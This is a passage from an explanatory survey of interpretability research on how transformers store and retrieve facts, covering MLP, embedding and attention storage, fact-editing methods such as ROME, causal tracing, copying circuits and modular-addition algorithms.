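After the last change, attention can select which tokens to pass on but can't transform them, so it lacks the weights that store facts in Nichani and colleagues' construction. The token vectors were also frozen, so they couldn't learn any facts.

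The researchers checked that the answers came from the MLP by replacing it with one that held different facts and testing the model without further training. More than 99% of the answers matched the new MLP, a measure they call fact-adaptive accuracy. If attention had memorised the old facts, the model would have kept giving the old answers.

This is strong evidence that these models depend on the MLP for their facts, but it isn't evidence that an ordinary transformer would store facts there. The researchers stored the facts in the MLP before they trained attention, and they removed most of attention's means of storing them.

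Accuracy on the facts used in training can't show whether a model reads those facts from its MLP or has memorised them in attention. In the 2026 experiments, models of a given size could handle roughly 2 to 8 times as many facts when they needed only 99% accuracy on this measure as when they had to pass the stricter swap test. The researchers conclude that attention was helping to store the facts.

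That reading is reasonable, but the difference may have other causes. The swap test required 100% accuracy, so part of the difference may come from the stricter threshold. Attention could also have learned to adjust its outputs to suit the weak points of one particular MLP, which would help with the original facts but fail after the swap. In that case, attention would store information about the facts, but not the facts themselves.

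### Editing facts by replacing the MLP

If one replaceable part of a model stores all the facts, they should be easy to change. Both teams tested this on sentences about books and their authors, using a one-layer transformer with a frozen MLP that stored the facts. A small trainable component handled the other words, and the model learned how much weight to give each part. When Dugan and colleagues swapped in an MLP that stored entirely different authors, the model named the new authors with more than 99% accuracy, and its loss on the other words rose by only about 3%.

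The 2026 experiments used 16,384 facts and changed up to 10% of them. For MLP swapping, the researchers trained a new MLP on the complete revised list. They compared this with AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME, three existing methods that edit facts by adjusting a model's current weights. The results below are for 10% of the facts changed.

| Method | Changed facts correct | Changed facts correct when reworded | Other facts still correct | Rise in perplexity on other words |
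|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 2% |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2% | 48.2% | 76.6% | 1% |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 0.3% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| ROME | 83.4% | 83.2% | 0.1% | 141% |

The existing methods failed in different ways. MEMIT changed almost nothing, while ROME made most of the requested changes but destroyed nearly all the other facts. AlphaEdit did much better with smaller batches, getting about 90% of the changed facts and 98% of the others right when 2% of the facts were changed.

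Swapping starts from a complete list of what the model should know, an advantage that has little to do with the editing method. The other methods were designed for large pretrained models, and the researchers had to adapt them to a one-layer model. The size of swapping's advantage also depends on the MLP. With a constructed MLP twice as wide, swapping scored above 0.98 on a combined measure where 1 is perfect, and the best existing method reached 0.847, up from 0.550 with the original MLP. For a pretrained language model, nobody has a complete list of the stored facts, and they may be spread over many layers.

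## Storing facts in token embeddings, with the MLP as selector

Nichani and colleagues gave every token a fixed random vector, so their models had to store facts in other weights. Token embeddings in language models are normally trained, so they can store facts too. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) proved that one subject's embedding can hold the answers to every question about that subject. The MLP layer then only has to select the answer to the given question.

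### One person and two relations

Suppose a model must know that Ann was born in Paris and died in London. Give each city a code made of 1s and −1s, such as $(1, -1)$ for Paris and $(1, 1)$ for London. Ann's embedding contains both codes, followed by a 0. The embedding of a relation has zeros in place of the codes and ends with the relation's number, which is 1 for "born in" and 2 for "died in":

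$$\text{Ann} = (1, -1,\; 1, 1,\; 0), \qquad \text{died in} = (0, 0,\; 0, 0,\; 2).$$

The attention layer gives both tokens equal attention and doubles the average, which adds the two vectors to give $(1, -1, 1, 1, 2)$. The MLP must now keep the second code and delete the first. If $j$ is the relation's number, the MLP computes a penalty $f_\ell = 2|j - \ell|$ for the code in place $\ell$, and turns each entry $v$ of that code into

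$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v - f_\ell) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-v - f_\ell).$$

With a penalty of 0, this equals $v$. With a penalty of 2 or more, it equals 0, because $v$ is always between −1 and 1. For "died in", the first code has a penalty of 2, so it becomes 0. The second has a penalty of 0, so the output is $(1, 1)$, the code for London.

The MLP contains no information about Ann, Paris or London, and it works for anyone whose embedding has the same layout. It also handles answers that several relations share, because each relation has its own place in the embedding. Such answers can produce ties in Nichani and colleagues' attention-only solution.

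### The theorem and its twin

The theorem covers $N$ subjects, $R$ relations and $N$ possible answers, where each relation matches subjects to answers one to one. A one-layer transformer can store all $NR$ facts with an embedding dimension of

$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

and an MLP whose number of neurons is proportional to $R \log N$. Each code has $6\log_2 N$ entries, enough for random codes to be easy to tell apart. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds only six entries per relation.

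The facts still take up space, but in the embedding table. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the construction needs 1,153 dimensions, so the subjects' embeddings contain 4.7 million numbers for 65,536 facts. In the trained models of Basareh and colleagues, the table's share of all parameters rose from 25% to 99% as the number of facts grew. When the researchers counted every parameter, the models for larger sets of facts stored about 2 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

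Ravfogel and colleagues give a second construction that stores the answers the same way but has no MLP. It uses $R$ attention heads, one per relation. If the question is where Ann died, the "died in" head attends to Ann's token and copies the second code. Every other head attends to the relation token, which has zeros where the codes would be, and so adds nothing. A deeper version needs only two heads per layer and $1 + \log_2 R$ layers. After the first layer, each layer discards half the remaining answers, so 16 relations take five layers.

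### Predictions about trained models

These constructions are existence proofs, but they also yield predictions about trained models that could have proved false. If the embeddings hold the answers, a simple map should be able to read each answer from an embedding, and changing one answer there should leave the others unchanged. The MLP should also work with entirely new facts, whereas an MLP that stored the facts itself would not.

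To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. They used uniform attention, as in the worked example, and an ordinary MLP with GELU. As a control, they trained the same models with the input embeddings frozen at random values.

With trainable embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect accuracy at every number of relations, whereas frozen embeddings needed at least 512 for 16 relations. In 128 dimensions, the layout in the proof would leave only 8 entries for each of 16 answers. Eight entries of 1 or −1 allow 256 different codes, far fewer than the 4,096 needed, so the trained embeddings must pack the answers more tightly than the proof does.

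The researchers then varied the number of subjects $N$ from 128 to 32,768 and searched for the smallest dimension $d$ that gave 95% accuracy with 8 relations. With trainable embeddings, $d$ grew with the logarithm of $N$, as the theorem suggests. With frozen embeddings, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to $N$ when the MLP had a fixed width, and to $\sqrt{N}$ when the MLP's width grew with $d$. Both frozen results are expected if the MLP stores the facts, because its parameter count is proportional to $d$ at a fixed width and to $d^2$ when the width grows with $d$.

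Ravfogel and colleagues did not compare their logarithmic curve with other curves. Basareh and colleagues made that comparison for a similar model with trainable attention. Across 11 sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, a statistical test rejected a power law but not logarithmic growth with an offset. When limited to the sets of up to 6,240 facts, the test could not reject a power law.

### Reading and changing single answers

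For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map from the subjects' embeddings to the vectors of their answers, then tested it on subjects they had left out. The map was almost always right when the model had enough capacity. The facts were random, so other subjects' answers could not help predict a new subject's answer, and the information must have come from the new subject's embedding. With frozen random embeddings, the map did no better than chance because those embeddings contain no facts.

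The direction a probe finds may not be one the model uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted two probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, one with ordinary least squares and one with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The least-squares probe fitted the years more closely. But changing the model's vectors along the least-squares direction brought its answers no closer to the intended decade than making no change. Changing them along the ridge direction roughly halved the error.

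Ravfogel and colleagues used ridge regression and also intervened on the vectors. They calculated the smallest change to a vector that, according to the linear map, would replace the answer for one relation. They then measured $A$, how often the model gave the new answer, and $C$, how often its answers for the other relations stayed the same. Their score is $\sqrt{AC}$, so an intervention that always produced the new answer but altered all the others would score 0. Scores were high in every set-up with enough capacity, but each is the highest from several simplified versions of the map.

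### Giving a frozen MLP new facts

The next test replaced all the facts at once. Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained model, drew new random answers for every subject and relation, and used the linear maps to calculate embeddings that should encode them. The frozen model answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly, whereas guessing would succeed once in 4,096 tries. An MLP that stored the old facts could not do this, so the result is strong evidence that the MLP had learned to select answers from the embeddings.

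Even a perfect selector might make some mistakes in this test, because an embedding has $d$ numbers but the vectors of its $R$ answers have $Rd$ in total. The calculation therefore usually finds the closest fit instead of an exact one.

In the frozen-embedding models, accuracy on new facts was close to chance. This control has limited value because the calculation depends on linear maps that had already failed in those models. When the researchers trained new subject embeddings and kept everything else frozen, some of these models reached high accuracy. Training can therefore adapt embeddings even to an MLP that learned to work as a lookup table. A test can distinguish a selector from a lookup table only if it gives the MLP new embeddings without retraining them.

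Dugan and colleagues got the opposite result when they swapped MLPs, but their models had frozen embeddings and an MLP that already stored the facts. The same kind of architecture can therefore store facts in different places, depending on which weights are trained.

### Errors in models that are too small

If an embedding holds several answers about a subject and the model has too few dimensions to separate them, the model should often answer a different question about the same subject. For example, it might name the city where Ann died when asked where she was born. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in models too small to learn all 65,536 facts. Their measurements can be used to compare trainable and frozen embeddings at similar accuracy.

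| Embeddings | Dimension | Accuracy | Share of errors that answer another question about the same subject | Median rank of the right answer, among errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | 24 | 6% | 78% | 36 |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 124 |
| Trainable | 48 | 59% | 84% | 3 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 7 |

Random errors would fall into this category only 0.37% of the time. The trainable model with 48 dimensions assigned, on average, 36% of the probability to the right answer and 34% to the subject's other answers together. Its output was therefore often a mixture of the answers in the subject's embedding.

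This kind of error also made up 39% of errors in one frozen model, so it is not unique to models that store facts in embeddings. Two questions about the same subject give the MLP similar inputs, which may be enough to cause some of these errors. The evidence for storage in embeddings is the large difference in this share between models of similar accuracy.

Questions with several steps test another limit. To answer "Who is the mother of Ann's wife?" in one pass, Ann's embedding would need to hold the answers to all two-step questions about her. With $R$ relations, there are $R^k$ questions about her with $k$ steps, or 65,536 for 16 relations and four steps. In models with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew. Accuracy stayed almost perfect when the models learned to write out each intermediate answer, because each name they wrote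 gave them access to another embedding.

### Which twin would training choose?

The main experiments can't show whether training tends to make the MLP or the attention heads the selector. Attention in these experiments is uniform, so each head weights every token equally and only the MLP could select.

Ravfogel and colleagues report similar results with learned attention, but their models had only one head, which applies the same OV weights to Ann's vector for every relation and so can't pick out a different answer for each. A fair test would train a model with an MLP and at least $R$ heads, then intervene on both layers to see which one selects the answer. The outcome is uncertain, because Smithline and Mascioli's freezing experiments found that on some tasks either layer could learn to do the work when the other was frozen.

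It is also unclear why training stores facts in embeddings when other weights could hold them. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise which nodes of a graph are connected. Models with frozen embeddings learned a lookup table, while models with trainable embeddings learned node vectors that reflected the shape of the whole graph, including relationships between nodes that never appeared together in training.

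Neither limited capacity nor speed explains this. The same architectures could learn the lookup table, and in wide models it formed within about two training steps, while the arrangement took about 100. But random facts have no overall structure for embeddings to reflect, so Ravfogel and colleagues' result may need a different explanation.

### Probes of pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained linear probes on five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. Each probe was trained to predict the output vector of an answer's first token from the model's vectors for the subject's name. They tested the probes on new subjects and counted a success only if the right token ranked first in the whole vocabulary. At the best layer, the probes succeeded on 58% to 66% of facts about people and 33% to 46% of facts about films, depending on the model.

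The probes did worse on the token embeddings than on later layers. Names often consist of several tokens, so a pretrained model may have no single embedding for a person. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the two ways of storing facts can work together. Lookups in the early and middle layers could add facts to the subject's vector, and later computation could select the one needed to answer the question.

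Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on sentences about real people, companies and other subjects, and it matched the theorem more closely. Probes recovered the answer 71% of the time from its embeddings and 52% of the time after its transformer block. When each name was a single token, the figure was above 97%.

These probe results are only correlational, because the researchers did not change the vectors in the pretrained models to see whether the answers changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows that a probe can rely partly on features that have little effect on a model's outputs. In Gemma-2-9B, removing features that a true-or-false probe shared with the model's own computation flipped up to 27% of outputs, while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%.

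Real facts are also easier to guess than random ones. A name can suggest a person's language, so a probe may succeed on a new subject by learning general patterns. When Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test with facts from Wikipedia, their probe of Llama-3.1-8B identified people's languages correctly 86% of the time but their birthplaces only 35% of the time. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly finds that linear maps for different relations are often interchangeable, and concludes that they mostly extract broad properties such as country or gender.

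There is causal evidence for some relations. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated the step from subject to answer by a linear map for each of 47 relations. In 48% of them, the map matched the model's answers for most subjects. They also used the maps to edit subjects' vectors, which changed the model's output. But Rohweder and colleagues found that in OLMo-3-7B, such a map matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals and only 7.5% of the time for people's fathers.

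## Where pretrained language models keep facts and copy text

Small models can store facts in attention weights, MLP weights or token embeddings, depending on how researchers build and train them. In the standard account of ordinary pretrained language models, MLP layers store facts and attention layers move information to where the model uses it. This account came from a handful of studies of GPT-style models between 2020 and 2023. Later work supports some parts of it and casts doubt on others.

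### MLP neurons as keys and values

An MLP neuron with input weights $w$ and output weights $u$ adds $\sigma(w^\top x)\,u$ to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls $w$ a key and $u$ a value, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues had done earlier. It proposes that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value promotes the tokens likely to come next.

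To test this, they sampled 10 neurons from each layer of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they collected the 25 passages from the training data that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 passages, and found at least one for each of the 160 neurons. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In higher layers, more of the patterns were about meaning, such as passages about television shows.

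The values fitted the proposal less well. The team used the model's output matrix to find the token that each value promotes most, then compared it with the token that followed the neuron's top passage. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers they matched for at most 3.5% of neurons, which is far above the chance rate of 0.0004% but leaves most values unexplained. A typical input also activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the token that the layer as a whole promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron.

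Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, updated this analysis by comparing neurons in newer models with the features of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few interpretable parts. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, neurons scored 0.71 and autoencoder features 0.78 on the kind of automated description test that He and colleagues used for small attention heads. When the researchers kept only the ten most active neurons at each token, the neurons' score rose to 0.77.

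However, neurons in a randomly initialised model scored 0.68 on the same test, so a good score is weak evidence that a neuron has stored anything. One of the researchers inspected 50 units of each kind by hand and found a clear pattern in only 14 neurons and 15 autoencoder features. The 2020 study had found patterns in every unit it examined, but it required a pattern to appear in only three of 25 passages.

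Ye and colleagues also tested whether changing a few units could alter a single fact about an entity, such as Japan's capital. It worked about 1% of the time with neurons and 0.2% with autoencoder features. The key-value formula holds for any MLP layer, trained or not, but single neurons are a poor means of changing single facts.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for facts by intervening on whole layers. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model get the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the same noise but restore some of the internal vectors from the first run.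 If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vectors carried enough information to recover it.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one residual stream vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

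In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored an early vector but held the later MLP outputs at their noisy values. The early vector then had almost no effect, so it must normally work through those MLP layers. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values did not have a similar effect. They concluded that the middle MLP layers recognise a subject at its last token and add facts about it to the stream, and attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

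They then introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), one of the editing methods compared earlier with MLP swapping. It treats the second matrix $W_2$ of one MLP layer as an associative memory. Let $k$ be the layer's hidden activations at the subject's last token, and let $v$ be an output vector that would make the model give a chosen new answer. ROME adds

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - W_2 k)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k},$$

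so that $(W_2 + \Delta W)k = v$. The matrix $C$ records how hidden activations vary together on ordinary text. If $C$ were the identity matrix, $\Delta W$ would have the same form as the weight change with which Dherin and colleagues imitated a prompt. Including $C$ reduces the disturbance to everything else in the memory.

The earlier vectors for France $(1, 0)$, Japan $(0, 1)$ and Peru $(0.6, 0.8)$ illustrate this. Suppose an edit changes the output for France by some vector $r$. Without $C$, the output for Peru changes by $0.6r$ and the output for Japan stays the same. If the researchers calculate $C$ from these three vectors, the output for Peru changes by about $0.37r$ and the output for Japan by about $-0.29r$. The edit now changes the outputs for both other countries, but the sum of the squared coefficients of $r$ for those two falls from 0.36 to 0.22.

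Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 invented facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After an edit, the model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so on 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the facts, but afterwards the true answer was more probable for only 40.4% of similar subjects. ROME worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the largest effects. Editing late attention layers instead taught the model to repeat the new statement but not to apply it more widely.

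### Why editing works where tracing finds little

On average, then, tracing and editing favour the same layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that this agreement disappears when facts are examined one at a time. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact with ROME at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers where that fact has the largest tracing effect.

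At layer 6, the standard choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits to layers 4–9 changed them easily.

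This result arises partly because tracing had little variation to explain. At every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability. But the conclusion held when Hase and colleagues scored edits on rewordings and on similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods. They also tried editing goals closer to tracing, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

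Their suggested explanation is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. In a toy model, three layers, A, B and C, add to Seattle's score, and the model answers "Seattle" if the total exceeds 2. Noise sets all three contributions to zero. An edit makes C add 6 to Paris's score, which is enough for the model to answer "Paris".

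| Contributions of A, B and C | Remove A | Add noise, then restore A | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, 0 | Wrong (1.5) | Wrong (1.5) | Paris |
| 2.5, 2.5, 0 | Right (2.5) | Right (2.5) | Paris |

In the first row the model needs both A and B, so ablation shows that A matters, but restoring A alone does not recover the answer. In the second row either layer is enough, so ablating A has no effect, but restoring it alone recovers the answer. Editing C works in both rows, although C stores no information about Seattle. Real experiments measure probabilities, so their effects are more gradual.

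Ablation can show that an answer depends on a component. Tracing can show that restoring the component's output is enough to recover the answer, and editing can show that changing the component's weights can alter the answer. None of these methods can show that the model stores the fact only in that component. In the toy model, the result of every test of A depends partly on B.

ROME's algebra also works for any matrix. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several matrices in Mamba, a language model with neither attention layers nor separate MLP layers. So a successful edit to an MLP layer is evidence about MLP layers in particular only if comparable edits elsewhere do worse. Meng and colleagues' edits to late attention layers did do worse.

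### Heads that extract the answer

If the MLP layers add many facts about a subject to the stream, the model must then select the one that answers the question. Tracing also leaves this step unexplained. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, testing GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple).

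They first prevented the last position from attending to the subject in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. The last position therefore seems to collect the relation ("is owned by") first and information about the subject afterwards.

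Next they listed the 50 tokens that the subject's vector promoted most and counted how many occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers nearly half did, far more than for the original token embeddings. This fits the finding that linear probes recover answers better from later layers than from embeddings. Cancelling the outputs of ten early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at the subject's position reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while cancelling attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

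Attention layers mostly performed the last step. For 68.2% of the prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position promoted the right answer above every other token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads did more than pass on the subject's most prominent attribute. This resembles the version of Ravfogel and colleagues' construction in which attention heads select the answer, except that here MLP layers supply much of the information.

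Some heads also seemed to hold facts themselves. Geva and colleagues multiplied the embeddings of a subject's tokens by a head's OV weights and checked whether the right answer was among the ten tokens that the result promoted most. At least one head passed this test in 30.2% of the cases where GPT-2 XL's attention had extracted the answer, and in 39.3% for GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these associations were spread over 150 heads, some of which held hundreds each.

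The researchers measured weights but didn't edit or remove the associations to see whether answers changed. The measurement is also approximate, because in a running model the heads read the enriched vector, not the bare embedding. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that heads only copy. Nichani and colleagues proved that OV weights can store facts, and these weights appear to store them.

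*The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, presents storage in MLP layers and storage in attention as competing hypotheses. Much of the evidence it lists for attention comes from experiments in which adjusting certain heads made a model more truthful, or made it rely more on the prompt or on what it had memorised. These experiments show that heads influence which information a model uses, but heads could do this wherever the information is stored. The survey also describes work on "knowledge circuits", in which researchers cut individual connections between components and found that recall depends on heads and MLP layers working together.

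### Early attention in Qwen models

The strongest recent challenge to the standard account is *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025). It repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model knew. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

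The follow-up tests gave conflicting evidence about how much Qwen-2.5-1.5B relies on attention. In one test, the researchers restored a vector in the stream and then cut one type of layer out of its path by holding that layer's output at its noisy value. They did this at the layers where tracing effects were most concentrated. Cutting out attention removed 8% of the restored effect in Qwen and 31% in GPT-2 XL, while cutting out the MLP removed 84% in Qwen and 70% in GPT-2 XL. By this test, Qwen relied on attention less than GPT-2 XL did. But in another test, setting the outputs of five neighbouring early attention layers in Qwen to zero sharply reduced the share of relevant words among the model's top predictions.

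Choe and colleagues trust the last test most because, they argue, information can get around a single blocked attention layer. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers. Another explanation also fits all three results. Most names have several tokens, and attention has to combine them at the last token before the model can identify the subject. Restoring early attention would then help because it delivers the intact name to the MLP layers. Cutting out those MLP layers would remove the benefit, and if early attention were blocked, they would receive only part of the name. On this reading, Qwen differs in how it assembles names, and its facts could still be in the MLP layers.

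Choe and colleagues explored differences in how models split names into tokens as a possible cause, but left the question open. Repeating the experiments with names that are a single token in every model could test this. The difference between families also has exceptions. Early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large when the researchers restored outputs and in Llama-3.2-3B when they blocked them, while one 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

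### How attention heads copy text

The evidence that attention copies text is much more detailed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 Small completes the kind of sentence that Chen and colleagues later used to test Pythia, such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". The model preferred the right name, Mary, to John 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 attention heads that work in three main stages:

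1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record the position of the first "John".
2. At the end of the sentence, a second group of heads reads this record and changes the queries of a third group so that they attend less to "John".
3. The third group, the name movers, attends mostly to "Mary" and copies it to the output.

Several tests support this account. The name movers' weights copy almost any name the heads attend to. If the account is right, the model should also make more errors when Mary's name is repeated too. Adding a sentence that mentioned her again raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John had no such effect.

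To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The circuit's 26 heads alone preserved 87% of the gap between the two names' scores. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little took over. Researchers who had started by ablating the name movers might have concluded that they were unimportant. The list of heads is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for combinations of heads whose removal would best expose what the circuit was missing, and found cases where the circuit and the full model behaved very differently.

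The circuit also includes MLP layers, since the researchers left them intact in the main experiments. GPT-2 Small could still do the task when they removed any single MLP layer other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. It is unknown what those layers contribute. Removing eleven layers at once may also have given the attention heads inputs unlike any in training.

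Heads in larger models copy more flexibly. Luger and colleagues found induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match on something other than the exact token. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because a feature for the vowel sound matched in the two words. It then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads matched words across languages, or a word with its opposite.

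Another head in the same model responded to geography. The team wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more strongly to the foreign city than to any other. In the residual stream, the vectors of a country and its own cities were slightly similar, with an average cosine of 0.17. The head's QK weights made this similarity strongly negative (−0.47), while the similarity between a country and foreign cities stayed near zero.

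So where this head attends depends partly on which cities belong to which country. It need not store those facts, since the similarity in the stream suggests they were already in the vectors it reads. But reversing a relation between two concepts is more than moving information. The pattern was much harder to see in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a", because an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position. Luger and colleagues consider the geographical pattern only part of what the head does.

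### How firm the division of labour is

Only attention layers can move information between positions, but both attention and MLP layers can store and transform it. The architecture therefore implies only the first half of the summary "attention moves information, and MLP layers store and transform it."

MLP layers tend to supply most of what a model recalls about a subject, an empirical finding that is fairly well supported for GPT models and most Llama models. Restoring MLP outputs, cancelling them and editing MLP weights have different weaknesses as methods, and on average all three point to early and middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name. MLP layers also hold generic word associations, as Chen and colleagues showed by truncating late MLP weights in Pythia. The localisation studies covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models, and HeadVis examined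 only a few heads of a larger one.

Researchers still disagree about whether the tendency extends to Qwen, how many facts attention heads store in their own weights, and whether a single fact has a definite location. Hase and colleagues' results are evidence against the simplest version of the idea that it does, in which finding a fact would tell researchers which weights to change.

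## Two algorithms for modular addition

Researchers can't yet trace a fact through every layer of a pretrained language model, so they argue from partial evidence about where facts are stored. Small transformers trained on arithmetic are simple enough for researchers to work out most of the computation. The favourite task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1.

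Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible pairs for $p = 113$. It eventually reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest, and they worked out its algorithm from its weights. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that similar transformers can learn a different algorithm, and that which one they learn depends on how much attention can vary with the input.

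### Adding angles or averaging points

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. With $p = 12$, the number $n$ is at an angle of $30n$ degrees, and its embedding contains the cosine and sine of that angle. So 1 is at $(0.866, 0.5)$ and 3 is at $(0, 1)$.

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, now called the clock, adds the two angles by multiplying sines and cosines. For 1 + 3,

$$\cos(30° + 90°) = 0.866 \cdot 0 - 0.5 \cdot 1 = -0.5,$$
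$$\sin(30° + 90°) = 0.5 \cdot 0 + 0.866 \cdot 1 = 0.866.$$

This point is at 120 degrees, the position of 4. The last matrix scores each possible answer by how well its position lines up with the point, so 4 scores 1, while 3 and 5 score 0.866.

Attention can help with the multiplication because a head multiplies the vector it copies by an attention weight. If the weight depends on one number and the vector on the other, the output contains a function of one number multiplied by a function of the other. Huben and Morris's constructed heads multiply $z$ by its sigmoid in the same way.

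The pizza algorithm averages the embeddings instead. The midpoint of 1 and 3 is $(0.433, 0.75)$, which lies at 60 degrees, half the angle of the answer. But 7 + 9 also equals 4, and its midpoint is $(-0.433, -0.75)$, on the opposite side of the circle. The MLP layer must therefore treat opposite midpoints alike. Absolute values do this, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, since $|z| = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. In a simplified version by Zhong and colleagues, the MLP layer turns a midpoint $(x, y)$ into

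$$\left(|x| - |y|,\;\; \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

For both 1 + 3 and 7 + 9, this gives $(-0.317, 0.612)$, at an angle of about 117 degrees. The answer 4 scores 0.69, ahead of 3 with 0.61 and 5 with 0.58.

The pizza's scores shrink as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, because their midpoint moves towards the centre.

| Sum | Midpoint | Clock's score for 4 | Pizza's score for 4 |
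|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | (0.50, 0.87) | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 + 3 | (0.43, 0.75) | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0 + 4 | (0.25, 0.43) | 1 | 0.40 |
| 5 + 11 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also $(0, 0)$, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish 5 + 11 = 4 from 1 + 7 = 8. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network's embeddings, accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles got every answer right.

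### Varying how much attention depends on its input

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues replaced the attention matrix $M$ of every head with

$$\alpha M + (1 - \alpha) J,$$

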